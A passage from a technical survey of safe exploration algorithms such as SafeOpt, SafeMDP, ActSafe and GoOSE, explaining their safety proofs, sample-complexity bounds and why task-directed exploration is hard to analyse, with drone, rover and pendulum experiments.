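Suppose the set has not changed for that long and some decision in R̄_ε is still missing from it. Then some missing decision x′ is a single step away, because if one step added nothing, further steps would add nothing either. So some x in the set satisfies q(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0. Since u(x) is at least q(x), this x is an expander, and its interval is therefore at most ε wide. That makes l(x) at least q(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′ and contradicts the assumption that x′ is missing. Each batch of Cβ²γ/ε² measurements must therefore enlarge the safe set unless it already contains all of R̄_ε.

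What remains is to count the batches. Each enlargement adds at least one decision, and the agent can never certify anything outside R̄₀, the set it could reach with exact knowledge of q. If |R| is the number of decisions in R̄₀, the set can grow at most |R| times. One further batch narrows the intervals of the possible maximisers to ε. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates the constraint, and that after n* rounds its best guess is within ε of the best decision in R̄_ε. Here n* is the smallest number with

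n* / (β²γ) ≥ C (|R| + 1) / ε².

Both β and γ are evaluated at n*, and γ accounts for measuring every function in each round. Full exploration enters the bound through |R|, which counts every decision the agent could safely reach, whatever its reward. Adding a thousand safe but useless decisions therefore raises the bound as much as adding a thousand promising ones.

The inequality may also have no solution. When β comes from a bound on the RKHS norm, β² grows roughly in proportion to γ, so n* is certain to exist for every ε only if γ grows more slowly than the square root of n. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, the bound of Srinivas and colleagues guarantees that γ grows this slowly in one dimension but not in ten.

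### How loose the bound is

Suppose the agent can reach 200 decisions, the noise has standard deviation s = 0.01, and the tolerance is ε = 0.1. Then C is about 0.87, and C(|R| + 1)/ε² is about 17,500. With β = 3 and an optimistic γ = 10, the bound is about 1.6 million measurements for the 200 decisions.

That is a worst-case bound, and the agent would need far fewer rounds. With so little noise, one measurement narrows the interval at a decision to about 0.06, which is below the tolerance. SafeOpt would therefore measure each decision at most once while its interval was still too wide. In every other round, the safe set would either grow or be complete, so about 400 rounds would be enough.

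Much of the gap comes from how the proof counts. It allows a full batch of measurements for each enlargement, as if the agent had learned nothing from earlier batches. But the inequality Σ w² ≤ Cβ²γ holds for the run as a whole, even while the safe set is growing. At most Cβ²γ/ε² rounds can therefore begin with a candidate whose interval is wider than ε, and every other round enlarges the set or finds it complete. The total is then at most

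Cβ²γ/ε² + |R| + 1,

or about 8,000 in the example, because the size of the reachable set is now added instead of multiplied. This tighter count leaves the algorithm's behaviour unchanged. SafeOpt still narrows the interval at every expander, including those that lead nowhere useful, and γ still refers to the whole domain.

Real runs are short. In one, Berkenkamp and colleagues used SafeOpt to tune two gains of a position controller on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. After 30 test flights, the agent had a reliable estimate of how performance depended on the gains and had not tried any unsafe setting. As the theory describes, the settings it tested were spread over the entire safe region, with more of them near the starting point and near the best setting.

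The drone ran a practical version that does not use L and certifies a decision directly from the lower end of its Gaussian process interval. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that several popular variants do the same. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this version is still safe if the intervals are valid. The known proof of full exploration no longer applies, however, and they concede that full exploration is difficult to prove for this version.

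The safety proof covers only the constraint the designer writes down. When Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a second controller for their drone and defined safety only by tracking error, the agent moved towards very aggressive settings, and they stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity, and the agent stopped expanding its safe set before reaching the dangerous settings.

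In another experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided some of the exploration. The drone had to fly a circle as fast as it safely could. If speed had been another setting to tune, SafeOpt would have explored the safe settings at every speed. They instead treated speed as a context, a variable set outside the algorithm, and always chose the highest speed for which the agent already had a safe setting. This raised the drone's speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second. Their theorem for contexts gives each context a separate bound, which includes the size of the set reachable in that context. The designer's choice of speeds reduces the exploration, but the proof still allows for full exploration at any given speed.

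### When the agent has to travel

A SafeOpt agent can try any certified decision next, but a rover has to drive to the place it wants to measure. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted the proof to this case. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, works in a finite set of states with known, deterministic moves. What the agent does not know is a safety value at each state, which must stay above a threshold. A new state joins the set that the agent may visit only if

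- the speed limit certifies that the state is safe;
- the agent can reach it in one move from a state it may already visit; and
- the agent can get back from it by passing only through certified states.

The last condition, that the agent must have a way back, comes from Moldovan and Abbeel. Their method had to solve a large linear program at every step. The outcome of each action is known in SafeMDP, so the method only has to search for paths in a graph.

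There is no reward in this problem, so the agent always travels to the most uncertain expander, along the shortest safe path. The proof is the same as SafeOpt's, with an extra argument that the return paths become certified too. After at most n* measurements, where

n* / (β²γ) ≥ C|R| / ε²,

the set the agent may visit contains everything in R̄_ε and nothing outside R̄₀. Here full exploration is the goal itself, so |R| in the bound is no surprise. The bound does not count the moves between measurements. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that always going to the most uncertain expander can mean long journeys across the safe region.

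They tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre piece of Martian terrain, in a simulation of a rover that can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. An agent soon got stuck when it ignored the need to return, and agents that ignored the safety threshold or moved at random attempted unsafe actions. Another agent obeyed all the safety rules but measured the most uncertain safe transition instead of the most uncertain expander. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations. Concentrating on expanders is therefore efficient when the aim is to map everything. In 2019, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause set out to improve on algorithms like SafeOpt, StageOpt and SafeMDP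 with GoOSE, which chooses where to expand according to the task.

### Learning to keep a machine stable

In the bounds so far, |R| counts controller settings or places on a map. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) applies the argument to a machine with partly unknown dynamics that has to stay near a target state, such as a pendulum that must stay upright. This is also the stability result in Berkenkamp's thesis.

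The agent has to learn the controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller brings the machine back to the target. To certify such a region, the agent uses a Lyapunov function v, a measure similar to energy that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step reduces v in the region where v is at most c, a machine that starts with v below c never leaves that region and eventually settles at the target.

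Since the agent does not know the dynamics exactly, it uses a Gaussian process to compute an upper limit on v after the next step. It can check only finitely many states, so it lays a grid over the state space and requires v to fall by an extra margin at each grid point. This margin, which grows with the grid spacing, ensures that v also falls at the states between grid points. The largest c that passes the test gives the certified region. The agent may try an action in a state if the next state is sure to lie inside this region, and it measures the state-action pair whose outcome is most uncertain among those allowed. Each measurement tightens the limits, which lets the agent improve the controller and certify a larger region.

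In this bound, |R| counts state-action pairs on the grid. A pendulum has two state variables, angle and speed, and one control input. With 100 grid points for each of the three, there are up to a million pairs. A cart that balances a pole has four state variables and one input, which gives up to ten billion pairs. A coarser grid has fewer pairs, but it needs a larger margin, so the certified region is smaller.

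*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects to the proof's assumption that the agent can take a measurement at any safe state. It argues that this amounts to having a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so the method does not apply to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent must continue from the state its last action led to.

### ActSafe

ActSafe, the algorithm that As and colleagues propose, learns from episodes of T steps. It is given the reward and cost of each state and action, but not the dynamics. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most d, so the guarantee limits the average cost, as in other constrained MDPs.

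The algorithm resembles SafeOpt, with policies in place of decisions. For each policy π, let P(π) be the highest expected cost under any dynamics consistent with the data. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

The term D(π, π′) bounds how much the costs of the two policies can differ, given how differently they act. It plays the same role as L · d(x, x′) in SafeOpt.

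Learning then has two phases. For the first n* episodes, ActSafe ignores the reward and runs the safe policy with the highest expected uncertainty about the dynamics, summed over the episode. In the second phase, it looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. As and colleagues argue that seeking reward from the start is not enough, because the best policy may lie outside the current safe set, and the agent can reach it only by first expanding that set.

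Their theorem compares the result with the best policy reachable in H expansions of the initial safe set. ActSafe is safe in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, and after n* episodes its chosen policy is within ε of that best policy, where

n* / (β⁴γ) ≥ (H + 1) T⁶ K / ε²

and K combines constants such as the noise level, the number of state variables and the largest possible reward and cost.

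The T⁶ in the required number of episodes comes from two steps in the proof. Ignoring constants, the error in a policy's predicted cost is at most Tβ times the total deviation along its path. After N episodes of exploration, this total is at most T²β√(γ/N) for every policy in the safe set. The error is therefore at most T³β²√(γ/N), which falls to ε once N reaches T⁶β⁴γ/ε². If episodes last 1,000 steps, the reward is at most 1 per step, and ε is 100 (a tenth of the highest possible total reward), T⁶/ε² alone is 10¹⁴.

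The bound contains H + 1 instead of |R| + 1 because there are infinitely many policies, so the proof counts expansions. The bound still does not depend on the task, since for a given H the first phase has the same length for any two reward functions with the same maximum. The capacity γ still covers all states and actions. By the end of the first phase, the agent can predict the cost and reward of every policy in the H-step set to within ε, including clearly poor policies. A designer who knew in advance that the best policy was only three expansions away could set H = 3, but the agent would still expand in every direction.

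The theorem also bounds only simple regret. Each episode in the first phase may miss out on the entire reward, and every later episode may still fall short by up to ε. The total shortfall the theorem allows therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe close to the theory on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole. ActSafe explored for ten episodes with a Gaussian process model and then had to swing the pole up. It incurred no safety cost while exploring. Two other agents incurred safety costs, one that relied on its model's average prediction and another, OPAX, that explored without regard to safety. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either.

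A second version learns from camera images and replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Its policy has 750,000 parameters, far more than SafeOpt can handle, but the theorem does not cover this version. For the first 200,000 of its 5 million steps, the agent collects data without having to be safe. In navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than earlier methods and scored slightly below the best of them, LAMBDA. On harder variants of these tasks with sparse rewards, it clearly beat an agent that pursued the reward from the start.

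The safety constraint can make exploration faster. In a cart-and-pole task with a sparse reward, ActSafe learned enough about the dynamics in 1 million exploration steps. OPAX had not done so by then, but found an optimal policy after 1.25 million steps. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe reaches the rewarding states sooner because it has a smaller region to cover, while OPAX also spends time in unsafe states. The extra exploration needed to cover the whole safe region therefore depends on how large that region is compared with the part the task needs.

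### A certified set of unknown size

The more recent *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) follows the pattern only partly. It studies systems that move continuously in time under random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. The agent chooses among controls described by m parameters, runs each chosen control Q times from the same starting conditions, and learns how the state is distributed at each moment. The agent may run a control only if the system is likely to stay in the safe region and end where it can be reset. The safety condition applies to each moment separately, so it is weaker than δ-safety.

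The agent always measures the most uncertain point in the set it has certified, without prioritising expanders or possible maximisers. It stops when the deviation is below a threshold η everywhere in the set. The information it can gain is limited here too, so it must stop after a bounded number of rounds. For sufficiently smooth systems, the bound is N = O(η⁻³) rounds of Q runs each, where Q is at least of the order of N³. If one ignores the constants, η = 0.1 gives 1,000 rounds of a billion runs each.

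Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that when their agent stops, it knows the dynamics, the safety probabilities and the chances of a reset to within a constant times η throughout its certified set. They leave the size of the final set to future work, whereas SafeOpt's proof goes on to show that a set with so little uncertainty must either grow or be complete. Their agent therefore has to learn about everything it certifies, relevant or not, without any guarantee that it will certify everything it could.

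How much the method certifies depends strongly on how cautious the agent has to be. Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle for 1,000 rounds in a square arena with strong random disturbances around one spot. They then compared the predicted probability of staying safe with the true one for 1,000 test predictions. When the agent had to keep the chance of leaving the safe region below 10%, the mean squared error was 0.70, which is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1. With a limit of 50% it was 0.37, and with no limit it was 0.002. The researchers attribute the improvement to broader coverage, because under strict limits the agent tries only a small part of the range of controls and has no data on the rest.

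## Why the proof breaks when exploration is aimed at a task

SafeOpt's proof works because the algorithm keeps measuring each expander until it knows the constraint there to within ε, regardless of the reward. Measuring only where the task requires it would take fewer measurements, but Berkenkamp gives two small examples in which this fails even though the agent stays safe throughout. In both examples, the agent runs one of three policies in each episode.

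### Two ways to get stuck

In the first example, the policy with the highest reward is unsafe, but the agent's data do not show this. The agent knows that the other two policies are safe. One earns a reward of 1 and is the best safe policy. The other earns less but resembles the unsafe policy, so running it gives the agent some information about whether the highest-reward policy is safe. An agent that pursues the highest possible reward will run this lower-reward policy to find out. If that policy can never provide enough information, the agent runs it forever and never earns the reward of 1, although it could have done so from the start.

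Suppose, for example, that the safety values of the unsafe policy and the similar one both have prior mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Even after unlimited trials of the similar policy reveal its value exactly, the unsafe policy's value still has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6. If the similar policy's value is 1, the estimate for the unsafe policy is 0.8, and with β = 2 its interval settles at −0.4 to 2.0. Because this interval includes both negative and positive values, the agent can never certify the unsafe policy as safe or exclude it.

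Other values give much the same result. As long as the similar policy is safe, the upper end for the other policy settles at 1.2 or more, so the agent can never rule it out. The agent can certify the other policy only if the similar policy's value is at least 1.5. Under this prior, a safe policy has a value below 1.5 about 87% of the time.

*Transductive Active Learning* calls the remaining variance the irreducible uncertainty: what is left at a point once the agent knows the function perfectly everywhere it may measure. An agent cannot simply wait until there is nothing more to learn, because noise makes every further trial slightly informative. With a noise variance of 0.25, the numbers are:

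| Trials of the similar policy | Deviation of the undecided policy | Information gained about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.699 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.490 |
| 100 | 0.601 | 0.509 |
| no limit | 0.600 | 0.511 |

The agent therefore needs a rule for when to give up on a policy. Berkenkamp points out that this rule also has to deal with policies that are safe by a tiny margin. Suppose a policy's true safety value is 0.01 and the agent can measure it directly, again with β = 2. The agent needs about 10,000 measurements to certify the policy, and a million if the value is 0.001. Any agent that finishes in reasonable time has to give up on some safe policies.

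According to Berkenkamp, safety filters that substitute the closest safe action have the same problem. The learner keeps proposing the unsafe policy and the filter keeps replacing it, as in the number-line example of Koller and colleagues.

This is not true of every filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. When the learner proposes an unsafe action, it receives the reward of the replacement action, so it learns that the proposal is worth no more than the replacement. In Berkenkamp's example, such a learner would eventually switch to the policy that earns 1. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter. However, their filter intervenes only when an action would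 take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. That set has to be known before learning starts, and the filter has to stay fixed during learning. In safe exploration, the agent has to discover the set, so the filter changes as it learns.

In Berkenkamp's second example, all three policies are safe, but the agent has so far certified only the two worse ones. One of these earns a decent reward but provides no information about the best policy. The other earns a very poor reward, but one trial of it would certify the best policy. An agent that always runs the certified policy with the highest reward will keep choosing the decent one and never certify the best.

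Suppose the rewards are 2 for the best policy, 1 for the decent one and −4 for the informative one. A single trial of the informative policy earns 6 less than the best policy would, and after that the agent loses nothing. If it stays with the decent policy, it loses 1 in every episode, or 1,000 after 1,000 episodes.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes both tendencies in its algorithm, which switches between two parts. The first part chooses measurements that would show whether further decisions are safe. Used alone, it would keep measuring at the edge of the safe set even after the set could no longer grow, and would move to the interior only after reducing uncertainty at the edge to very low values. The second part chooses measurements that reveal the best value within the current safe set. Used alone, it would effectively stop expanding the set once the optimum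 no longer seemed likely to lie near the edge, even if the true safe optimum was still outside it.

Full exploration avoids both traps because it ignores the reward. In the numerical example, a rule that allows measurements only where the deviation is at least 0.1 stops measurements of the similar policy after 25 trials. The poor but informative policy is an expander, so SafeOpt would measure it.

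### An optimistic agent with a safety check

Berkenkamp tried to keep the efficiency of task-driven exploration by starting from an agent without safety constraints. Many such agents choose the policy with the highest expected reward under their model. Berkenkamp shows that this can fail even in a one-step problem, where the agent may keep repeating the first choice that turns out better than its prior estimate. He instead proposes an optimistic agent, which plans a path by assuming that each step takes the system to the most favourable next state within the confidence interval.

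Let J(θ) be the true expected reward of the policy with parameters θ, and J̃ₙ(θ) its optimistic estimate in episode n. The agent runs the policy θₙ with the highest optimistic estimate. If the true dynamics lie within the confidence intervals, the estimate for the best policy θ* is at least J(θ*), and the estimate for θₙ is at least as high again. So

J(θ*) − J(θₙ) ≤ J̃ₙ(θₙ) − J(θₙ).

The agent's shortfall against the best policy is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimated the policy it ran. If it predicts a reward of 10 and receives 6 on average, the shortfall is at most 4, and the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the path. Running the policy produces data from that path, so a bad episode is also informative. The information capacity limits how often such episodes can happen, and Berkenkamp obtains a cumulative regret that grows more slowly than the number of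 episodes. The result requires βᵀγ to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes, where T is the number of steps in an episode.

Safety enters in Algorithm 5 of the thesis, which repeats four steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest optimistic reward whose optimistic path stays at least a margin ε inside the state limits.
2. Check whether this policy is safe under every model consistent with the data.
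3. If it is, run it. If not, overrule it and run a certified path that provides information about the safety of the proposed one.
4. Update the model with the new data.

Berkenkamp proves two things about the proposals in step 1. If the agent ran all of them without the check, the regret bound would still hold, compared with the best policy that keeps the margin ε. And a proposal is certain to be safe once the deviations along its optimistic path add up to no more than

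ε / (2β L̄ᵀ⁻¹), where L̄ = 1 + L_f + 2βL_σ.

L_f and L_σ limit how fast the dynamics and the deviation can change. This condition can be extremely strict. With L_f = 1, L_σ = 0.5, β = 2, ε = 0.1 and episodes of ten steps, the total deviation has to fall to about 0.0000001. The check in step 2 may well pass sooner, because it uses the confidence regions directly.

The proof lacks a limit on how often the agent overrules its own proposals. Berkenkamp suggests choosing the certified path that provides the most information about the proposed one. He expects this to work well in practice, but found it difficult to analyse in continuous spaces. The thesis leaves analysing such an algorithm, which does not fully identify the system, as an open problem.

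### From certified policies to full exploration

Berkenkamp's reasons for thinking that a proof would need full exploration amount to an argument in five steps:

1. The agent runs only certified policies.
2. An optimistic regret proof needs data from the policy the agent proposes, and the safety check withholds them.
3. The proof therefore has to bound the number of overruled rounds separately.
4. For that, every overruled round must use up a fixed share of a finite stock of uncertainty.
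5. Learning aimed at one target guarantees no fixed share, and the stock that researchers know to be finite is information about the whole domain.

The first step is too strong, because an agent can run part of a policy without certifying all of it. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, follows an uncertified policy one action at a time and switches to a backup policy when the next action might break the safety budget.

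*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) goes further by acting even when no control input is certified. Its controller monitors a function h that falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. Normally it applies an input only if the lower confidence bound on the rate of change of h is high enough. When no input passes this test, it briefly applies the one with the highest upper confidence bound, collects a measurement and tests again. The test includes a buffer, so it fails while the system is still some distance from the edge. The method is designed to find a certified input before the system reaches the edge.

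Like GoSafe, both methods depend on danger developing slowly enough for the agent to react. If a bad controller setting makes a drone flip before anything can intervene, the agent must go back to certifying whole policies.

The second step fails in linear problems, where overruling a proposal does not withhold all the data about it. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the reward and constraints are linear functions of that action. The learner has access to a quantum device, but its safety check does not depend on this. If the proposal is b and the known safe baseline is u, the agent runs

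a = (1 − ρ)u + ρb,

with the largest share ρ between 0 and 1 that it can certify. Each such trial contains a scaled-down version of the proposal's effect. For example, suppose the baseline is safe by a margin of 0.2, and the actions and constraint vectors have length at most 1. A mix containing 10% of the proposal is then safe whatever the proposal is. The agent needs about 100 times as many measurements as it would if it ran the proposal directly, but it does learn about the right thing.

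This works because a linear function on the line between two actions is determined by its values at two points. Without linearity, a mixture of two policies may behave unlike either one. If one policy steers a drone to the left of a tree and another steers it to the right, their average steers it into the tree. Nonlinear systems therefore need a different argument. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that when a system strays far from the path predicted for a plan, the deviation also reveals an error in the model.

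The third step assumes that the proof has to count overruled rounds. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids counting them by adding a separate exploration phase. The agent first tries random decisions from a set given in advance until, with high probability, its certified set contains the best decision. It then chooses optimistically within the certified set, so none of its choices need to be overruled.

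The length of the first phase is an input to the algorithm, so someone has to know in advance how much exploration is enough. The random trials are also not aimed at the task. In the numerical example above, if the remaining safe policy carried no information about the third policy, no amount of random sampling from the two safe policies would certify the third. A separate phase replaces the count of overruled rounds with a count of exploration rounds, which can be just as hard to keep small.

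SOOPER avoids the count in another way, by bounding the reward lost when the backup policy takes over. Takeovers that lose almost no reward then do no harm, however often they happen. SOOPER is the strongest objection to the third step, but its proof requires a safe backup policy that varies its actions at random.

### How uncertainty runs out

The fourth step describes how the existing proofs limit the number of measurements. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) gives the simplest version. The agent measures only in the pessimistic safe set and only where the uncertainty is at least ε, so every measurement provides at least a minimum amount of information. The total information available need not be finite, provided it grows more slowly than the number of measurements, as the capacity γₙ does for smooth functions.

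A proof doesn't need each overruled round to use up a fixed share of the stock. Suppose the stock is 5 units and the nth overruled round uses up at least 0.5/n. These amounts shrink towards zero, but they add up to more than 5 after about 12,400 rounds, so there can be no more overruled rounds than that. But if the nth round uses only 0.5/n², the total never exceeds 0.83, and the stock never runs out.

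The agent stuck on the unsafe policy is in the second situation. The nth trial of the similar policy provides only about 0.22/n² units of information about the undecided one. The total information available about the undecided policy is only 0.51 units, but the agent can keep gaining smaller and smaller amounts of it forever.

A proof can again guarantee that each measurement gains a minimum amount of information if measuring stops once uncertainty falls to a tolerance, as in the rule that ended this study after 25 trials. But each of those measurements reduces uncertainty about the policy the agent actually runs, so the total in the proof becomes the information available about every policy the agent might run. If there are many such policies, that total is the information capacity of the whole domain. Aiming at a target reduces the total but removes the guarantee that each round gains a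 minimum amount of information.

The fifth step would make this unavoidable, but *Transductive Active Learning* provides the best evidence against it. Let S be the set where the agent may measure, and A the set of targets it wants to learn about, which may lie outside S. The paper defines γ_{A,S}(n) as the most information that n measurements in S can provide about A. This is never more than the capacity of S, and can be much less. In the numerical example, where S is the similar policy and A is the undecided policy, it never exceeds 0.51 units, while the information about the similar policy itself reaches 4.1 units after 1,000 trials and keeps growing.

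To turn this smaller stock into a rate, the paper assumes diminishing returns, known as submodularity: a measurement is worth no more after other measurements than before them. If the agent always chooses the measurement that provides the most information about the targets, the value of its choices can then only fall. The nth choice is worth at most an nth of the total. Under this assumption, and for a function drawn from a known Gaussian process, the variance at every target x satisfies

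σₙ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C γ_{A,S}(n) / √n,

where C is a constant and η²(x) is the irreducible uncertainty, or 0.36 in the example. The second term is the part that data can remove, and it shrinks at a rate that depends on the targets. So learning aimed at a target can have a guaranteed rate after all, although the agent may still be undecided about the target at the end.

The assumption of diminishing returns is a serious restriction. Suppose one instrument shows the target value plus an unknown offset, and another shows only the offset. The second alone gives no information about the target, but it becomes very useful once the agent has read the first, so returns increase. For the information-based rule, the paper proves diminishing returns exactly when the targets include everything the agent may measure. The rule is then undirected, and with equal noise everywhere it becomes ordinary uncertainty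 sampling. For directed learning, the paper relies on the assumption holding approximately.

The confidence intervals also depend on the whole domain. When the unknown function is fixed instead of drawn from the Gaussian process, the paper's multiplier β contains √γₙ, where γₙ is the capacity of the full domain. An agent that has reduced σ at its target using very little information may still need a wide interval, because β depends on how much it could have learned elsewhere.

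Safe optimisation adds another difficulty because the targets and the certified set change every round. The paper's targets are all decisions that might be both safe and optimal. This helps with both of Berkenkamp's examples, since the agent will run a poor policy if it provides information about a promising one, and an undecidable policy is only one target among several. The theorem for this setting guarantees that after some finite number of rounds n*, the agent's best guess is within ε of the best decision in the largest reachable safe set, but it does not express n* in terms of the task. In tests on two artificial problems and on tuning a quadcopter's controller, the directed rules matched or outperformed SafeOpt and the other safe methods.

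### When there is no list to work through

With a finite list of policies, the agent can escape the first trap by crossing policies off. It studies a promising policy until it knows the constraint to within ε at every certified policy that could help certify it. If the promising policy is still uncertified, the agent crosses it off. Each policy can be crossed off only once, so the process must end. Turchetta and colleagues used a rule of this kind in GoOSE the same year. Berkenkamp, a co-author, notes that the analysis relies on the algorithm exploring the entire space in the worst case.

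In a continuous space, ruling out a single policy achieves nothing. A controller gain of 0.7 has infinitely many neighbours, such as 0.7001, that look just as promising, and an optimistic agent will propose one of them next. The agent has to rule out whole neighbourhoods, which requires a limit on how much safety varies within each one. A proof that counts these neighbourhoods is again counting over the whole space, much as the stability proof counts grid points.

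When the dynamics are unknown, the target changes as the agent learns. The agent in Algorithm 5 tries to learn about an optimistic path computed from its current model. Each measurement changes the model and therefore the path, which may then lead through different states. The agent may have learned a lot about the old path without coming closer to certifying the new one. It may also be unable to measure on either path, since both can pass through states it cannot yet safely visit. Berkenkamp adds that in continuous spaces it is hard even to determine whether the agent could ever learn something safely.

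### Whether the limit lies in the proofs or in the problem

Suppose the agent's certified region has K points along its boundary that act as gates. One gate opens the only safe route to a goal, and the others lead to dead ends. The agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal. To find out whether a gate opens the route, the agent has to take measurements there, and those measurements provide no information about the other gates.

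If nothing distinguishes the K gates in advance, the agent has to search them one by one. Whatever order it chooses, there is a version of the problem in which the right gate comes last. Choosing the order at random reduces the average number searched to (K + 1)/2, or about 500 if K is 1,000. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the agent needs to estimate each value with a standard error of 0.1, it needs about 25 measurements per gate, or about 12,500 in total on average. No better proof or algorithm can avoid this search, because the agent needs the information to solve the task.

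Formal results on simpler problems support the same conclusion. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) considers an agent that must find the best of several options, each with its own safety threshold. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of trials that adds up two terms for each option. The first is for showing that the option is not the best, and it grows with the inverse square of how far the option falls short. The second is for locating the option's safety threshold. The bound applies even to a learner given a list of safe choices at the start. For continuous systems, Prajapat and colleagues have since derived a lower bound for learning unknown dynamics, and they accept that in the worst case their task-driven algorithm may have to learn the dynamics everywhere.

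In a variant of this example, the agent knows where the goal is and that the route through gate 7 would be at least as good as any other. If gate 7 turns out to be safe, the agent needs 25 measurements, however many gates there are. SafeOpt would go on to measure the other gates if they could enlarge its safe set, and its bound would grow with the size of the region behind them. The task doesn't need these extra measurements, which come from the algorithm and its proof.

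Many problems will fall between these two. For example, if only 40 of 1,000 gates could lead to something better than the agent has already certified, it has to check those 40 and can ignore the rest. If the constraint is smooth, measuring at one gate also gives information about its neighbours, so the agent may need to check fewer. Even when it has to check every gate, it does not have to map the dead ends behind them, whereas full exploration would have to map any that were safe to enter.

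A bound based only on the size of the safely reachable set is the same in all these cases, so it must always allow for an exhaustive search. A tighter bound would need to replace |R| with the number of places that could still matter to the task, given what the agent knows about the reward. That number would equal K when all the gates look alike and 1 when the agent knows that gate 7 is the one to try.

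## Goal-directed exploration with full exploration as the worst case

Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) as an add-on, so that any existing learning algorithm that ignores safety, such as GP-UCB, can work under a safety constraint without being changed. The algorithm acts as a planner and proposes the decision it would try next. GoOSE then finds out whether the agent can safely try that decision, and measures the constraint only for this purpose.

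### From a proposal to a verdict

GoOSE keeps two sets. A decision joins the pessimistic safe set under the same rule as in SafeOpt. The optimistic set uses the upper ends of the intervals and subtracts the tolerance. A decision x belongs to it if

u(z) − L · d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0

for some z that is certified or has already joined the optimistic set. The optimistic set therefore contains everything the agent might still certify if the unknown values turned out as high as the data allow. GoOSE repeats both operations until nothing more joins. In a chain of m decisions where each one certifies the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 rounds to add them all, and GoOSE needs one. If the decisions are places on a map, both sets also leave out places that the agent could not reach or could not return from.

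The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a decision x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* is already certified, the agent tries it and the planner learns the reward.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the undecided decisions by how much it would help to certify them on the way to x*.
4. It picks the highest-ranked target that a certified decision might certify directly. Among the certified decisions that might do this, and whose intervals are still wider than ε, it measures the most uncertain one.
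5. It updates both sets and repeats steps 3 and 4 until x* is either certified or no longer in the optimistic set. If x* has dropped out, the planner must propose something else.

The ranking can follow any rule. Turchetta and colleagues suggest linking neighbouring decisions into a network, giving each link a weight, and ranking each decision by its lowest-weight path to x* through the optimistic set. If every decision has the same rank, GoOSE behaves like SafeMDP and measures the most uncertain expander, wherever it is.

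The tolerance ensures that step 5 ends. Suppose L = 1, ε = 0.05, and only one certified decision z could certify x*, from a distance of 0.2. GoOSE certifies x* once l(z) reaches 0.2 and discards it once u(z) falls below 0.25. One of these has happened by the time the interval at z is no wider than 0.05. If q(z) is 0.18, GoOSE discards x*, and if it is 0.26, GoOSE certifies x*. If it is 0.22, either outcome is possible, so GoOSE may discard a decision that could be certified if q(z) were known exactly.

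This rule gets the agent out of Berkenkamp's first trap, in which it runs a safe policy forever to learn about an attractive policy but can never determine whether the attractive one is safe. In the numerical version, the safety values of the two policies have a correlation of 0.8, which puts them 0.63 apart in the kernel distance. If L = 2, the agent can use the safe policy to certify the attractive one only if the safe policy's value is at least 1.26, but its true value is 1. With ε = 0.4 and β = 2, GoOSE stops considering the attractive policy as soon as the upper end of the safe policy's confidence interval is below 1.66. This takes two trials if both measurements equal 1. It never takes more than 25, because by then the interval is narrower than ε.

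Given the data, the attractive policy could still be safe, but GoOSE discards it because the optimistic set depends on what the agent could certify, not on what could be safe. The planner then proposes the policy with a reward of 1, which the agent can run from then on.

GoOSE also avoids the second trap, in which the agent can certify the best policy as safe only by running one with a very poor reward. The planner may propose the best policy before the agent has certified it, and GoOSE then runs the poor policy to find out whether the best one is safe.

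### Why the ranking does not affect the bound

The main theorem holds for every ranking rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates the constraint. And after at most n* measurements of the constraint, where n* is the same bound as SafeMDP's, the pessimistic set contains the optimistic set, so no proposal remains undecided. By then the agent has certified everything in R̄_ε, the safely reachable set at tolerance ε, so the bound still grows with |R|, the number of decisions the agent could safely reach.

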